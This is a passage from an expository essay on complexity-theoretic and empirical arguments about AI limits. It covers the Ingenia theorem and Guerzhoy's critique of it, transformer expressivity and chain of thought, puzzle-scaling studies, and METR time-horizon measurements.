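The claim that the best agent is only slightly better leaves out what computer scientists call constant factors. Complexity theory describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and ignores how long each step takes. Two agents can face the same growth while one, with better chips and better-written code, runs a thousand times faster. How much this matters depends on the problem. In the same amount of time, a thousandfold speed-up lets an agent handle problems about 32 times as large if the task takes n² steps, but adds only about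 10 to the largest n it can handle if the task takes 2ⁿ steps.

Small advantages can also have large effects, especially in competition. Gwern compares the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his best. Based on their ratings, Komodo should score about 94 percent of the points. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Go is at least as hard as chess by most measures of complexity, and machines have far surpassed people at it too.

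These replies are good answers to the claim that complexity theory by itself makes AI weak. But they do not show that approximate solutions are good enough for every task, as they are for planning a route, where an almost-shortest route is nearly as good as the shortest. An almost-correct key to a good cipher is useless. If improving an AI includes steps that need an exact answer in this way, heuristics may not help with them, and nobody has shown how much of AI research is like that.

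### The Ingenia theorem

Unlike these arguments, a theorem by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, is about learning from data. They want to refute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close. They accept that the mind is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle, and they allow that it might run quickly. But they argue that *finding* such a program from examples of human behaviour is intractable.

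The theorem is named after a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can collect error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A string of n bits describes each situation, and another string, which may differ in length, describes each behaviour. In every situation, some of the possible behaviours count as human-like. The finished program must fit into K bits of memory.

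The standard for success is extremely low. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, a program that picks at random succeeds 1 percent of the time. The engineer's program has to beat that rate by a margin that shrinks no faster than 1/n^d, where d can be any fixed number. If n is 1,000 and d is 2, the margin is one in a million, so a success rate of 1.0001 percent is enough. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than a similar fraction. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and the Ingenia theorem is that it is intractable.

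They prove it by a reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive samples that each consist of an n-bit string and a label, 0 or 1, together with a guarantee that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts the label correctly every time.
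- No program of at most k bits is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

You have to find out which. The second formula effectively means "no better than tossing a coin". With δ = 0.5, it allows an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/1,024 when n = 100, and 1/2 + 1/2¹⁰⁰ when n = 10,000.

Labels that a program can predict perfectly may be hard to tell apart from random ones. For example, if someone generates the labels with a good cipher and a secret key, a short program containing the key predicts every label, but the labels look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Van Rooij and colleagues build their theorem on Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 proof that learning problems of this kind are NP-hard, and the theorem does not depend on ciphers.

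Now suppose that somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, so that chance is one half, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method on some samples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times (but only polynomially many) and keep the best program.
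5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will almost certainly find one that does better than chance in one of its runs. If no good program exists, it can't find one. The whole procedure is therefore very likely to answer Perfect-vs-Chance correctly, and it is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution if, as nearly all experts believe, randomised algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems quickly. So there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

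Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They say that any AI engineers produce in the near future must be wrong in exponentially many situations, and that if it seems human-like, people haven't tested it rigorously enough. They also argue that building one mental capacity at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way of making the parts and putting them together would be a fast way of making the whole. If this is right, it supports premise 5 as well as premise 2.

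The step to premise 5 has a gap even if the theorem is sound. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or human-level" AI, but in the theorem a program succeeds only when it does something a person would do. Strong AI does not require this. A chess program that makes moves no human would consider can still play very well, even though it imitates people poorly.

### What the proof requires of the learner

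The main objection comes from Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, the examples come from human behaviour. In the proof, however, the learning method has to work on whatever samples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which could be unrelated to people, such as the output of a cipher. A method that learned human behaviour well but failed on ciphers could not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the contradiction would not arise.

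According to Guerzhoy, the proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from *every* source of examples. Computer scientists have known results of this type since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The proof's conclusion resembles the part of the no-free-lunch theorems that holds without averaging, which is that every learner does badly on some task. It leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the bad cases.

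Guerzhoy compares this with satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. SAT is NP-complete, but an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time if each condition has the form "at least one of these two statements is true", a case called 2-SAT. So you can't conclude that a particular list is hard just because SAT is hard in general, since the difficulty depends on which conditions are on the list.

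Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would apply to tasks that machines have already learned. In 2012, neural networks learned to predict the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If you replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct ImageNet label" throughout the proof, no mathematical step changes, so the proof would equally show that learning to label these photographs is intractable.

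A defender might answer that ImageNet is a narrow task, whereas human perception handles an unlimited range of situations. Guerzhoy agrees that image recognition in general is unsolved. But the same substitution also works for the almost trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which stays easy however large the images get. Since the proof applies just as well to brightness as to human behaviour, it can't identify anything that makes human behaviour hard.

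Van Rooij and colleagues require only that an algorithm be able to generate samples from the source of examples in polynomial time. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has also treated this restriction as significant in public comments. It excludes some sources but still allows ciphers and strings of nonsense that no person would produce.

Their other defence is that the theorem gives a lower bound. They argue that the real problem must be harder than the ideal one because real engineers have messy data and need much better results than 1.0001 percent. This would follow if every change from the real problem to the ideal one made it easier. But the ideal problem also requires success on every source, which makes it harder, perhaps enormously so, and nobody has shown that the simplifications outweigh this.

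### Barriers to repairing the proof

The theorem might still be true of human behaviour, but this proof does not show that it is. Proving it would first require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, or at least of some property of it that makes learning hard. Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess. Each regularity rules out some of the sources that make the general problem intractable, and it is unclear what would be left.

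A more promising repair starts from the fact that people can carry out algorithms. Someone with pen and paper can encrypt a message, so some human behaviour is as unpredictable as a cipher. Guerzhoy finds this less damaging than it sounds. Learning the procedure may become much easier if the training data include the person's intermediate steps. If the data leave those steps out, the task becomes artificial. For example, nobody without the key can predict messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key used only once, and we would not normally call a person unintelligent for failing to do so.

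People may also rarely use algorithms that no one has used before. If they mostly follow known procedures, and the training data includes code for those procedures, a learner could pick them up from the code without inferring them from inputs and outputs.

Inductive bias is a further obstacle to an impossibility proof, because a learner's assumptions may happen to suit human behaviour, as the design of convolutional neural networks suits natural images. Children, perhaps the clearest example, learn to behave like people from a few years of experience, presumably because evolution has given them suitable assumptions, yet they would do no better than anyone else at predicting a cipher's output. Guerzhoy claims only that no mathematical proof rules out a suitable bias for machines, not that one exists or that anyone will find it.

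### Not computable, not tractable or not learnable

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) separates five kinds of claim that people often conflate when they argue about what machines "can't do". One is that no computer could perform a task, however long it ran. Another is that the task is computable but would take too many steps. A third is that a machine could perform the task quickly but could never learn how from a feasible amount of data. The other two are that language models can't represent what they would need, and that human language is not a computational process.

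The physicist Roger Penrose made a claim of the first kind when he argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that human thought goes beyond anything an ordinary computer can do. Selmer Bringsjord made a related argument against Chalmers, that ordinary computers can never create machines of a higher computational class. Chalmers replied that intelligence does not depend on computational class. He argued that if human thought is computable, then mice, apes and Einstein are all in the same class despite their very different levels of intelligence, and there is no reason to think that people are near the top of it.

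McDermott's argument, most of Walsh's, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument from the "frame problem" all concern the number of steps. The frame problem is roughly the problem of working out which of your beliefs a new piece of information affects. It is intractable in general, but Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, and a machine would not have to either.

Although the Ingenia theorem is about intractability, Guerzhoy counts it as an argument about learning, because van Rooij and colleagues accept that the finished program might run quickly. Guerzhoy says the same of Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. Large neural networks can probably represent such a model, so the open question is whether they can learn it from text. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are about learnability once they are stated precisely.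 Experiments on how much data learners need for particular tasks bear on these arguments more directly than worst-case theorems do.

Guerzhoy also raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks that *producing* a human-level mind is intractable. The Earth is a physical system that has produced such minds. If no physical process could do this in a feasible amount of time, then either P = NP after all, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The second option can't be dismissed, because observers would exist only on planets where it happened. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this possibility in their response to Chalmers. Chalmers granted that it weakens the argument from evolution, but he took the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses as evidence that we were not simply lucky.

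Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution never had to infer a mind from a record of human behaviour, so its success does not contradict their theorem. That is true, but engineers can also train systems by trial and error against a test, which is closer to what evolution did. The argument from evolution also does not show how quickly engineers could succeed, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of organisms.

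## What a fixed neural network design can and cannot compute

Nearly all large language models use one architecture, the *transformer*. Researchers have found limits on which problems it can solve that hold whatever values training gives its parameters. These limits test premise 2 more specifically than theorems about learning in general do. Most of them apply to a single pass through the network, whereas a running system makes many passes.

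### A fixed amount of work per token

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words such as "walk" and "ed". A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, called *attention*, updates each token's list with a weighted average of information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that seem relevant. The second is a small network that processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to choose the next token. It then adds that token to the text and runs the whole stack again.

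The amount of arithmetic in a pass depends on the length of the text, not on how hard the question is. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) measured this for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Every 17-token input took 109,243,372,873 operations, or about 6.4 billion per token, whether it was a request to explain renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

The design also fixes how many steps the model can perform in sequence. A longer text gives each layer more work, but the layer does all of it in parallel, and the number of layers stays the same. A model with 40 layers performs 40 rounds of computation whether it is given a ten-word question or a hundred-page report.

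### Five shuffled cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody keeps swapping two of them. The task is to say where each cup ends up.

| Places swapped | Order of the cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |

Tracking the order of five objects through a series of swaps is easy if you follow the swaps one at a time, because there are only 120 possible orders and you just have to remember the current one. But a 40-layer transformer that has to answer in a single pass can't go through a thousand swaps one at a time.

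The network could instead combine the swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together amount to one rearrangement of the cups, and so do the next two. If each round merges neighbouring rearrangements, 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. This is far quicker, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so a network with a fixed number of layers can't handle sequences beyond a certain length this way.

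Some similar puzzles have a shortcut that avoids this growth. If somebody turns a coin over repeatedly, you only need to know whether the number of turns is odd or even. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that eight layers of an idealised transformer can work this out for any number of turns, and that some fixed number of layers is enough for every puzzle in a large family that mathematicians call soluble. This family includes the puzzle with four shuffled cups but not the one with five. No one knows a shortcut for five cups, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

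### Constant-depth circuits

The main theorem behind this belief comes from Merrill and Sabharwal (2022). *The Parallelism Tradeoff* compares the transformer with a threshold circuit, a network of simple gates. Each gate outputs 1 if at least (or at most) a set number of its inputs are 1. The *depth* of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with the same depth for inputs of every length, although the number of gates may grow polynomially with input length.

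Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. They build a small circuit for each part of each layer and join these circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the combined circuit. They assume that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. This assumption is fairly generous, since real models use a fixed precision such as 16 or 32 bits.

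The theorem needs no unproved conjecture, but most of its consequences do. The five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, as *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains for the equivalent shell game. NC¹ circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, much like the method of merging pairs. If TC⁰ circuits could track the cups, they could solve everything in NC¹. So tracking five cups is beyond a single pass only if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which nobody has proved. It is not even known whether TC⁰ is smaller than P, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

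One of Merrill and Sabharwal's examples, computing the permanent of a matrix, needs almost no conjecture. The permanent is a sum like the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Merrill and Sabharwal cite Eric Allender's 1999 proof that threshold circuits of a slightly more restricted kind can't compute it. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) places transformers within that restricted kind, so together the results imply that transformers can't compute the permanent in one pass.

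Recent events give some reason for caution about the unproved conjectures. Since 1999, researchers had derived many hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve a standard NP-complete problem. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false (Fortnow and Gasarch, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, then raised it to 96 percent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), after AI systems proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. Neither result settles the separate conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

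Merrill and Sabharwal limit their theorem to "large enough" inputs, so a transformer may solve short cases of a problem that it cannot solve in general. The theorem also concerns a single output, and they note that their setup does not cover a model that conditions on its own earlier output.

### Limits without conjectures

Another kind of proof relies on how much information a layer can pass along. Answering "Where was Ann's mother born?" takes two look-ups, one in a list of mothers and one in a list of birthplaces. The proof in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) divides a problem like this among three people, who each hold part of it. If one layer could always solve the problem, they could use that layer to get the answer while exchanging fewer bits than the task requires, which is impossible.

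*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), by Chen, Peng and Wu, extends this approach to several layers. They prove that a transformer with L layers can't perform a certain sequence of L look-ups over n tokens if its width is at most n^(1/2⁴ᴸ). Width here means the number of attention units per layer multiplied by the length of each token's list and the number of bits of precision. This was the first lower bound for several layers that did not depend on a conjecture.

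The theorem restricts real models very little. It proves that every fixed depth has a limit, but the limit it proves is far longer than any text that could exist. With a width of only 1,000, one layer is certain to fail once n reaches 1,000¹⁶, or 10⁴⁸, tokens. With two layers, the figure is 10⁷⁶⁸.

### The argument from computation per token

Sikka and Sikka draw a much stronger conclusion. They estimate that a pass takes about N² × d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of each token's list. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve some problems in, say, n³ steps that they can't solve in n². Sikka and Sikka therefore argue that a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" when a task takes n³ steps or more.

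The 1965 theorem implies that some problems need more computation than one pass can do. But the argument equates the work for one token with the work for a whole answer. One of its examples is listing every string of k tokens. With two possible tokens and k = 10, the list has 1,024 strings, or 10,240 tokens. The model runs a separate pass for each token, so the total computation grows with the length of the answer.

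Their second example, multiplying two n × n matrices, stays within the limit even for a single pass. The matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt length N is at least 2n² tokens. If n = 100, the ordinary method takes a million multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million. Faster methods exist. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, report that OpenAI has proved that the best possible exponent is 2.25, compared with 3 for the ordinary method.

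The third example is checking that a traveling salesman's route is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka assume that the checker must compare it with every other route, which would be infeasible for any computer. This is a good reason not to trust an agent that says it has checked every route, but the limit isn't specific to language models.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that "reasoning" models, which write many tokens before they answer, escape the limit, because each token still comes from the same basic operation and the number of tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. The first reason is weak because each token adds another pass through the model, so the total computation grows. They also grant that several models working together can "obviously" achieve more, and it is hard to see why several models could exceed the limit when one model running thousands of times in succession could not.

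The second reason holds for tasks that need exponential time, but token budgets are now large. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's system used very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens for each of the hundreds of mathematical results released in October 2026. Even the small Llama model would perform more than 6 quadrillion operations to write a million tokens.

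### What writing down the steps adds

A model's *chain of thought* is the intermediate text it writes before its answer. For the cups, it could write the new order after every swap, such as CBADE, then CEADB, and so on. To write the next entry, it has to find the latest order and the next swap, then exchange two letters. This task is the same for the thousandth swap as for the first, so a fixed number of layers is enough for each entry, and writing the entries in turn supplies the sequential steps that a single pass lacks.

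*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Li, Liu and colleagues, proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate a circuit of T gates in T steps of chain of thought, as long as T grows only polynomially with the input length. Roughly, the model computes one gate per step and writes down the result, which later steps can look up.

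Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), examine how much the length of the chain affects what a transformer can compute. The table combines their results with others that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey. The idealised form of attention differs slightly between rows.

| Length of the chain for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
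|---|---|
| None, or a fixed number of steps | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

The results in the last two rows depend on simulating a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. A transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so at each step it writes down the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

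A transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve only problems in P, but the same is true of any ordinary computer running in polynomial time. The chain removes the limit specific to transformers but not the limits that apply to computers in general.

A transformer can also add steps without writing more text. In a *looped* transformer, the text passes through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looping can reproduce any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of rounds.

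### Memory, programs and many instances

A chain of thought must fit in the model's *context window*, the largest amount of text it can process at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. A model with a fixed window and fixed precision has only finitely many possible states, so strictly speaking no real model can do everything a Turing machine can.

External memory makes this limit much less important, because a system can then process far more in total than fits in its window at one time. A model with access to files could track a million swaps by processing a few thousand at a time, saving the current order (only five letters) to a file, and starting again with an empty window.

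Being able to run programs helps even more. A loop of two or three lines can solve the cup problem by exchanging two entries in a list for every swap. The model writes those lines in a few dozen tokens, and an ordinary computer runs them. The number of swaps the system can track then doesn't depend on the transformer's depth, which matters only for whether the model can write the program.

Many instances of a model can also divide up the work. A hundred instances could each combine 10,000 swaps into one rearrangement, and another could combine the hundred results. In principle this adds speed but doesn't expand the range of problems the model can solve, because one instance with enough time and memory could do all the parts in turn. Some tasks can hardly be divided. If each step scrambles the result of the previous step, extra instances may be idle until that result is ready.

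### Three meanings of "bounded architecture"

An AI's architecture can be called bounded because of a limit on each step, on the whole running system, or on what training will find. The theorems about TC⁰ limit each step. They still hold when a transformer can write and run programs, since every token still comes from one shallow pass, but the system no longer has to solve a problem in one pass. If the system can choose its successor's architecture, even the limit on each step can change. For example, Gated DeltaNet updates a fixed-size memory as it goes through the text, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* cites a proof that one version of this design can track any number of cup swaps in a single pass.

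A system that rewrites its program or changes its architecture still cannot solve every instance of an undecidable problem or, if P ≠ NP, solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Its time, memory and energy are also finite. But people face the same limits, so these limits do not show that a machine must fail at simpler problems than people do.

The remaining limit is that training may never find the parameters that the theorems about chains of thought prove to exist. Merging pairs, for instance, would take only eight rounds for 256 swaps. But *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that small transformers trained on sequences of up to 256 variable updates, including swaps, did not fully learn the task even at those lengths. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) shows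 theoretically that rewarding a model for correct final answers can teach it to reason step by step, but only with suitable training data.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that a limit on each step might help training, because it leaves fewer wrong patterns for the network to learn. They have no evidence for this, but inductive bias can help in the same way.

Being able to run programs only partly removes the limit on training. A model that has not learned to track cups can write a loop that tracks them, but only if it has learned enough to write the loop. A system that designs its successor faces a different limit instead, because it has to find a better design and a way to train it. AI models have begun to contribute to the theory behind such designs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* used Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to develop a numerical construction for one of its proofs about Gated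 DeltaNet. This is still far from a system designing its own successor, but it does mean that a model's architecture need not restrict it to thinking about similar architectures.

### Are current neural networks a poor basis for general intelligence?

Some critics think the limit on training is severe enough to rule out general intelligence with current methods. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) expects a general AI to be adaptable and creative, to have common sense, and to remember problems it has dealt with before. Sublime argues that neural networks are unlikely to achieve this, citing game-playing systems as part of the evidence. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat top players at the video game StarCraft II, but it could initially play only one of the game's three races and only on maps it had trained on, whereas even weak human players have no trouble with a new map.

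Neural networks also need a lot of practice. AlphaGo Zero played about 196 million games of Go against itself, which Sublime estimates would take a person 44,750 years at two hours a game. But it needed no human games and found moves that surprised the best players. Its slow learning did not prevent superhuman play in Go, which takes little computation to simulate.

In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) makes the more general objection that neural networks destroy old knowledge when they learn something new. A network trained on one task and then on another usually gets much worse at the first. This happens even though the same network has enough capacity to learn both tasks when it trains on them together. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data, but the more the system learns, the more examples they have to store and repeat. A language model can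 pick up a new task from its prompt, but its parameters stay the same, so Erden doesn't count this as learning.

A system can reduce forgetting by keeping what it learns outside its parameters, in notes, programs and databases. This probably works well for facts and procedures that people can put into words. It may work less well for skills such as handling tools in an unfamiliar kitchen, the kind of case Erden has in mind. Developers can also train a new model on the old and new data together. Forgetting therefore adds work to each round of self-improvement but does not stop it.

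Erden also objects that nobody can understand a neural network's inner workings well enough to connect them with the exact methods of older AI, such as logic and planning. But language models can use such methods from outside the network. Leech and colleagues count 372 open mathematical problems in OpenAI's October release, and 42 percent of the results come with a complete proof that Lean, a conventional proof-checking program, can verify. Nobody needs to understand the network for this, because Lean checks only the finished proof.

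Some predictions about what neural networks can't do have gone out of date quickly. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic and that AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of Fortnow's proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits to having "failed to imagine" that AI models would be finding the proofs themselves within five years. Fortnow still thinks that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, and in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) tells readers not to expect a solution from AI soon.

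Mathematics suits AI because proofs are written in symbols and a program can check them, so AI's success there is weaker evidence about tasks that involve physical skills or slow experiments. But Erden does not regard the weaknesses of current networks as permanent limits on AI. Erden proposes a new kind of learning system, modelled on recent work in evolutionary biology, that would keep old knowledge and have parts people can understand. Erden thinks such a redesign could make a technological singularity a "grounded prospect", contrary to premise 5.

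## How performance changes as tasks get harder

Researchers can test premise 2, that every learner fails beyond some level of task complexity, by making a task harder in small steps and recording where a model starts to fail. Some teams have done this with puzzles, and a few of their results appear to show the limit that the premise predicts. Others measure difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. By that measure, the tasks at which models start to fail have become much longer in a few years.

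### Puzzles of increasing size

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem at increasing sizes. GPT-4 got 59 percent of its answers right when multiplying two three-digit numbers, and almost none with longer numbers. A version of GPT-3 they trained on many multiplications was nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones. The team concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training and had not learned the general procedure.

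Two years later, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple ran a similar test on reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used four puzzles whose size they could set exactly. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river. The researchers compared each reasoning model with an ordinary counterpart, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3.

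On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles, both kinds scored zero, so reasoning only delayed the collapse. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to write less, even though they had room left in their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

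*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, argues that some of these failures came from the test itself. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. At about 10 tokens per move, writing out that solution would take about 330,000 tokens, but the models could produce only about 64,000. When they could instead write a short program that prints the moves, they solved the 15-disk puzzle. Some of the river puzzles also had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three. The models still lost points for failing to solve them.

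These objections are correct, but they don't account for all the failures. The models also failed with 10 disks, where the solution fits into about 10,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the reasoning models, could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but not the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. This also supports another point in the reply, that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty. If complexity means the number of moves, there was no single level at which the models failed.

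### How small errors add up

The models may have failed at 10 disks because they made occasional slips. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the answer, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting 100 steps right | Chance of getting 1,000 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
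| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

On a graph, the fall from 37 percent to 0.004 percent would look like a sharp limit on the model's ability, although the thousandth step is no harder than the first. Small gains in reliability also make much longer tasks feasible. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9 percent right has an even chance of completing 693.

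The formula assumes that nobody notices a mistake, so it no longer applies once a system can check its work. Suppose the model gets 99 percent of steps right, and a checker catches 99.9 percent of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. The model redoes any step the checker rejects. About one step in 100,000 then goes wrong unnoticed, and the chance of getting 1,000 steps right rises from 0.004 percent to 99 percent. Redoing the rejected steps takes about 1 percent more attempts.

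Majority voting can also correct some errors, without a separate checker. If three copies of the model attempt each step and make independent errors, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03 percent. With voting, the model would then complete 1,000 steps without an error about 74 percent of the time.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle Apple had used. Their version had 20 disks and takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produced one move, and the system asked for the same move again until one answer led the vote by a large enough margin. Without correction, even a 50 percent chance of solving the puzzle would require an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves.

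This result shows that the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was not a limit on what systems built from language models can do. But the researchers had divided the task into steps and given the model the strategy, so it only had to carry it out. Voting also fails if all the copies share a misconception, and many tasks don't divide into steps that anyone can check right away. A team that chooses a poor research question, for instance, may not find out for months.

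### METR's time horizon

Puzzle sizes are hard to compare with each other or with ordinary work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

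In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein gives examples of tasks and how long they take people. A person needs a few seconds to guess from the file names which of several files contains a password, and GPT-2 could do this in 2019. Writing a 20- or 30-line script to process a small data file takes a few minutes to half an hour. One of the long tasks, repairing a neural network in which somebody has scrambled the numbers that represent words, takes a machine learning engineer about eight hours.

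METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The original results for GPT-5 correspond to an h of 137 minutes and a b of about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 66 percent chance on a one-hour task and 26 percent on an eight-hour task. It falls gradually and never reaches zero, although METR chose this type of curve in advance, so the fit is not evidence against a sharper limit.

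A task counts as long only if it has to be done as a whole. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a few minutes for people who know how, but fewer people know how to do the second. Rein replied that METR left expertise out of the measure on purpose. Models could already answer science questions that few people can, yet they still failed at slightly complicated errands, and METR wanted to measure what they lacked.

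### How fast horizons have grown

The table gives METR's estimates for several models. The first four come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised METR's tasks and estimates.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
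| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR made the last estimate in March 2026, using an early version of the model. The horizon had grown more than 270-fold since GPT-4. METR found that it doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days for models released since 2023, and every 89 days for models released since 2024.

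The intervals are wide because METR had too few hard tasks left. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and people had completed only 5 of those under test conditions. METR estimated the times for the rest and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. The revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, from 2.3 hours to 3.6, although the model had not changed.

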